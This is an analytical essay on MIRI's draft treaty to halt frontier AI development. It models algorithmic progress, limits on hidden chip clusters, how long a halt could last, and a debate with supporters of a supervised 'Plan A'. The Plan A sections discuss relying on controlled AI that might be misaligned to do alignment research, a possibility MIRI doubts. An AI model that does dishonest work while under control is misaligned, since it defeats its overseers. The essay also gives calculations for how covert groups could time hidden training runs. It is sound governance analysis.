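The table shows when today's best models could be matched, but MIRI mainly fears much stronger ones, and nobody knows how much stronger they would have to be. If superintelligence took a hundred times more effective compute than the frontier run, each date would be 4.2 years later at threefold annual progress, or 1.5 years later at 20-fold. If progress slowed to a quarter of its speed, these delays would be four times as long. If superintelligence needed a different kind of algorithm, closer to the brain's, the table would not apply.

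The table also assumes that developers start with an untrained network, but the draft would let them keep existing models and add up to 10^23 FLOP of approved post-training. None of the published rates measures how quickly algorithmic progress would make that post-training more effective, and this may be the largest gap in the calculation.

Distillation makes the faster rows too pessimistic about anything beyond today's frontier, because a halt would stop the supply of stronger teachers.

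The dates for 10^22 FLOP are the least reliable. They require a 50,000-fold reduction in compute, which is more than Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Some of the methods behind past reductions work well only in large training runs. Magic's recent model shows that about 10^23 FLOP can now train a very capable model, but no one has shown anything similar with 10^22.

Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with a 7.2-fold saving in compute. Another invention that useful would shorten a halt by 2.6 years if compute requirements had been falling 2.1-fold a year, and by about seven years if they had been falling 1.3-fold a year. A successful research ban slows average progress, so a rare large discovery would take more years off the halt.

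### Where lower limits run out

An international body could postpone all these dates by lowering the training limit, but the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall with it. Otherwise a hidden group could simply ignore the new number. To hold the capability within reach of an unmonitored cluster constant, the permitted cluster has to shrink as fast as algorithms improve:

| Yearly fall in compute | From 16 H100s to 8 | From 16 to 1 | From 16 to a tenth of one |
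|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 20-fold | 3 months | 11 months | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 8 months | 1.2 years |

The first column shows the next step that Scher and colleagues suggest, which adds very little time. The last column is roughly where expensive home computers begin to matter. If algorithmic progress ran at a quarter of the speed, every figure would be four times as long, and the permitted cluster would shrink to a single chip after ten years at best and under three at worst.

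Inspectors would struggle before then, since Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. The draft's initial limit is therefore below the cluster size that inspectors could reliably detect, and each lowering of the limit would widen that gap.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because governments had trouble detecting them. A chip treaty on the same principle would set its limit at a few hundred or a thousand chips, where governments could catch most violators, and accept more danger below that. MIRI prefers a lower limit that governments could only partly enforce. It would deter some violations, since people who own thirty chips would have to declare them or risk prosecution, but it couldn't give a rival government much assurance of compliance.

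The draft asks governments to make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips. Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of every chip at least as powerful as an H100 but left this out because they expect few loose chips to remain after governments have catalogued the clusters. Governments would find it hard to avoid requiring registration once even a handful of chips mattered.

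Chips that report securely on their own use could also help. Based on estimates from 2024, Scher and colleagues think engineers would need two to five years to develop versions that are secure against a covert state adversary. They hope that retrofitting old chips would take another one or two years if governments were already tracking them. At threefold progress, the first secure chips might arrive about when single H100s became dangerous. At 20-fold, they would come too late unless the research ban had already slowed progress. They also wouldn't help with chips hidden at the start of the halt.

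### What a hidden cluster could do

One reader of the draft thought a limit of sixteen chips was far too strict, calculating that sixteen chips would need about 2,000 years to repeat the largest training run of 2025. Even if algorithms improved tenfold, 64 chips would still take fifty years, so the reader thought the treaty could safely permit 64. A member of MIRI's team replied that a faster number format would halve these times, and that the draft was meant to keep people below 10^24 FLOP in any case.

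The larger problem is the tenfold allowance, which amounts to less than 5% a year over fifty years. At recently measured rates, algorithmic progress would use it up in seven months to two years.

A hidden group would also do better to wait than to start a thousand-year run. As long as another month of waiting shortens the run by more than a month, the group should keep its chips for experiments and let methods improve. Let R be the number of years the run would take with the methods of the first day, and let a be the natural logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain. The group should start when the run would take 1/a years, and the earliest it can finish is

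T = (1 + ln(aR)) / a

With the faster number format, R is about 1,000 years for sixteen H100s, 160 years for a hundred and 16 years for a thousand. This gives the earliest finishing dates for a model as good as the frontier model of the first day:

| Yearly fall in compute during the halt | 16 hidden H100s | 100 hidden H100s | 1,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.3 years | 5.6 years | 3.5 years |
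| 10-fold | 3.8 years | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 20-fold | 3.0 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 60-fold | 2.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |

A halt that slowed 20-fold progress to a quarter of its speed would change that row to 10, 7.7 and 4.7 years. Finding the thousand-chip sites, so that only sixteen-chip ones remained, would then gain more than five years, compared with less than a year and a half without the slowdown. Chip inspections and research restrictions therefore make each other more effective, and a treaty that handled only one of them well would lose much of the benefit.

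These figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. They assume that the hidden group always has the best methods in the world, but in practice it would have few colleagues and would need some of its chips to test ideas. The reader who proposed 64 chips also noted that a small cluster lacks the memory to train a frontier model. Better methods may solve that problem too, since they often produce smaller models.

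Countries outside the treaty would have larger clusters and could do research in the open. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that these countries' algorithmic progress could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in compute, but expects that a state with few chips would need many years to get there. That seems right if the state has to make most of the discoveries itself. Its chips would also wear out, and the United States, China and their allies control nearly every step in making new ones. But a country that starts with thousands of chips and attracts a few hundred leading researchers from treaty members would be a much more serious problem.

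### Decades or five years

MIRI wants a treaty that could last for decades, though it doesn't claim the world will certainly need that long. Scher and colleagues write that a pause of around five years "might reduce risk substantially compared to the current race" but might also be too short. They argue for preparing for a long halt because leaders can end it early if researchers solve the problem sooner. One critic complained that the draft blurs the difference between needing decades and possibly needing them, and agreed only that the world might need them.

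The two aims make very different demands on the research ban. If the training limit stays at 10^24 FLOP, the following rates would keep the first day's frontier capability above it for a given time:

| Length of the halt | Fastest permissible yearly fall in compute | As a share of 10-fold progress | As a share of 20-fold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.5-fold | 54% | 41% |
| 10 years | 1.9-fold | 27% | 21% |
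| 30 years | 1.2-fold | 9% | 7% |
| 50 years | 1.1-fold | 5% | 4% |

A cap on compute might achieve the five-year halt almost by itself. A thirty-year halt would require the research ban to work about as well as Scher hopes, slowing algorithmic progress to a tenth of its earlier rate or less, and to keep working through several changes of government. It would also take luck in avoiding large algorithmic breakthroughs. Both halts would be easier to achieve if the dangerous level of capability is well above today's frontier.

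The draft suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need to have spent several years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work on superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse. Development might then resume in a single project under worldwide monitoring. Scher and colleagues add that leaders may want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power, and that finding them would probably take years even if alignment turned out to be easy.

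These conditions are sensible but hard to test. Methods that have worked for years on weak models can still fail on a much stronger one, and under a halt researchers would have no stronger models to test them on. Expert consensus would also be hard to reach, because researchers in the field disagree about so much. A government could claim that the conditions had or hadn't been met, depending on whether it wanted to leave the halt.

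Yudkowsky and Soares rule out a permanent halt. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that research probably can't be stopped completely, so somebody would eventually find much more efficient methods or evade the ban. They guess that holding humanity at its present level forever would take draconian control over what people think and do. They also consider a permanent halt a poor choice, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be.

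Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to end a halt by using the time to make people smarter through biotechnology. They hope this would produce researchers capable enough to get superintelligence right on the first attempt, without the trial and error that science normally depends on. With genetic changes made before birth, this would probably take at least a generation, since children need about twenty-five years to grow up and become scientists. Methods that worked on adults would be quicker, but no existing method comes close to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Of all the proposed ways to end a halt, this one depends most on the halt lasting thirty years, as in the thirty-year row of the table.

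Safety research could shorten the halt. Scientists who study how today's language models work may find out how to build better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to understand AI well enough to make it much more efficient long before they understand it well enough to make it safe. The draft doesn't solve this problem. A halt needs alignment research to succeed, and some of the most useful alignment research might have to be secret.

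### When to give up on a halt

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement may not last as long as the world needs it to. Leaders might one day have to compare the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence with the risk of ending the halt and building it themselves.

Suppose, for illustration, that an open, careful project started today would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, that another year of research would reduce this to 18%, and that a covert project would certainly end in catastrophe if it built superintelligence. Waiting a year is then safer if the chance of a covert project doing so in that year is below about 2.4%. That condition is easy to meet early in a halt. Later, better algorithms put superintelligence within reach of smaller groups, and each further year of safety research may achieve less. At some point waiting becomes more dangerous than starting the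 open project, even for a leader who fears AI as much as MIRI does.

In practice, leaders would know neither number, so a false alarm could end the halt just as a real secret project could. Intelligence agencies have both overestimated and underestimated weapons programmes, and companies that wanted to resume work would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the threat from secret rivals.

Leaders might also have very little time. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At half speed in a low-precision format, it would need a little over eight days to perform as many operations as Grok 4's whole training run. The draft leaves such centres standing so that people can keep using existing AI, so a country that expelled the inspectors could begin a frontier run at once. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. They note that a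 country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments decommissioned the chips and the factories instead, but they decided against this to balance safety against political viability and the benefits of current AI.

The draft relies on enforcement to sustain a halt. A country that withdraws must spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes measures against anyone who then races for superintelligence, ranging from sanctions and cyberattacks to the seizure or destruction of hardware. Most countries would take these threats seriously, but carrying them out against the United States or China would mean a confrontation between nuclear powers, so a halt can probably last only as long as both governments want it.

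The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than half a century, which is some evidence that a long agreement is possible. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. The world has survived those exceptions, but Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence outside their agreement as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, an AI agreement with four exceptions would be a complete failure.

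### The case for a shorter halt

Supporters of Plan A would use a similar system of inspections to slow AI down, pause when necessary, and then let developers build stronger systems step by step under supervision. In an online debate with advocates of a longer halt, one supporter said the main reason for preferring this plan was that such agreements are fragile. This supporter had taken part in several war games in which countries tried to maintain such a regime, and it often broke down. Over thirty years, a country might pull out at the worst moment, and more countries might become able to build dangerous AI. If an agreement is likely to last only a few years, the participants should do as much safety work as they can in that time.

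People disagree about what safety research needs. Researchers need time, but they also benefit from money, talented colleagues, compute for experiments, and strong models to use as assistants and study. A strict halt gives them time but restricts several of these other resources. Plan A's supporters would keep scaling up to the most powerful systems that people can confidently control, even if nobody is sure that those systems share human goals. They would then use those systems to do as much alignment research as possible before scaling further.

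Scher and colleagues think that relying on AI to do alignment research would be "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". The first systems able to help might be too weak to solve the hard problems quickly, and stronger ones would carry more of the risk that the research is supposed to remove. The plan also needs those early systems either to be aligned already or to do honest, useful work despite being misaligned, and MIRI doubts both. The two camps seem to disagree mainly about this. People who expect controlled AI to do good alignment research will find a thirty-year halt wasteful, while those who don't will see Plan A as a slower version of the race.

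Supporters of a halt replied to several of the other objections. They said that an international body could grant exceptions, for example by giving a government safety team a data centre once independent experts had confirmed that it needed one. They also argued that a long pause need not end in a sudden rush, because governments able to stop development could choose to restart it slowly. And they saw little difference in how the two plans would end, since under both an international body would allow stronger AI after developers had presented good evidence that it was safe.

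The supporter of Plan A replied that a body that had started to approve new development would in effect be running Plan A. The remaining difference is over evidence. Plan A's supporters would accept a convincing argument that people can keep a system under control, whereas MIRI wants the alignment problem solved first. The supporter also thought that a longer delay would improve the world's chances, and was sympathetic to pausing until people could become smarter. Plan A includes a switch to that approach if controlled AI proves unhelpful.

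Both sides agreed that politics was not decisive. Governments would have to build most of Plan A before they could impose a full halt, so campaigners for either would want the same things for years. People who dislike technology companies might prefer a full halt, because Plan A involves automating large parts of the economy.

The calculations above favour Plan A if research restrictions work poorly. If a halt can last only three or four years, its founders should plan how to use that time, even if they intended the halt to last longer. But if developers scaled up for five years under Plan A and then found that they couldn't trust their systems, the world would have to fall back on a full halt with better algorithms, more chips and far stronger models than it has now. That halt would be much shorter than one that started today.

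### What a later start costs

A year of normal progress before a halt narrows the gap between a capability's compute requirement and the limit as much as four years at quarter speed during the halt. Suppose a capability needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP today and requirements normally fall 10-fold a year. If a halt began now and slowed progress to quarter speed, the requirement would take 10.8 years to fall to the Strict Threshold. If the halt began a year from now, it would hold for only 6.8 years, and the capability would arrive three years sooner. If requirements normally fell 20-fold a year, the same delay would shorten the halt from 8.3 years to 4.3. Negotiators could make up the lost time by setting a lower limit, but only as far as inspectors could find the smaller clusters it would cover.

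A delay would also leave more chips to find. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the growth of new additions since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, a two-year delay would leave six to eleven times as much capacity to track. Most of it would be in data centres too large to hide, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If inspectors missed one chip in a thousand, they would miss six to eleven times as many after the delay as they would at the same rate today.

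Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two governments that MIRI wants to lead the agreement could therefore find more than four-fifths of it on their own territory, which makes the task easier than it sounds.

A halt that began in 2028 rather than tomorrow would also leave more capable open models in circulation. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone with suitable chips would keep that ability even if a halt began tomorrow.

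A halt that starts late might also come after AI can automate AI research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence, and that Astra might be the model that got there. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he left users to judge for themselves. Axios also reports that other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. If models like these can do much of the research without people, the draft's main tool, limits on training, will no longer be enough.

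Delaying a halt has some advantages. Leaders won't sign anything like this agreement today, but a frightening accident or a few more years of progress might persuade them. Engineers could also use the time to develop chips that inspectors can check remotely. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits later, so that governments could act before they were ready for a full halt. This is probably the only realistic way to begin, but the early stages would do little to slow algorithmic progress. Locating chips early would preserve the ability to enforce a halt later, but each year before the research limits took effect would still make the halt end about four years sooner.
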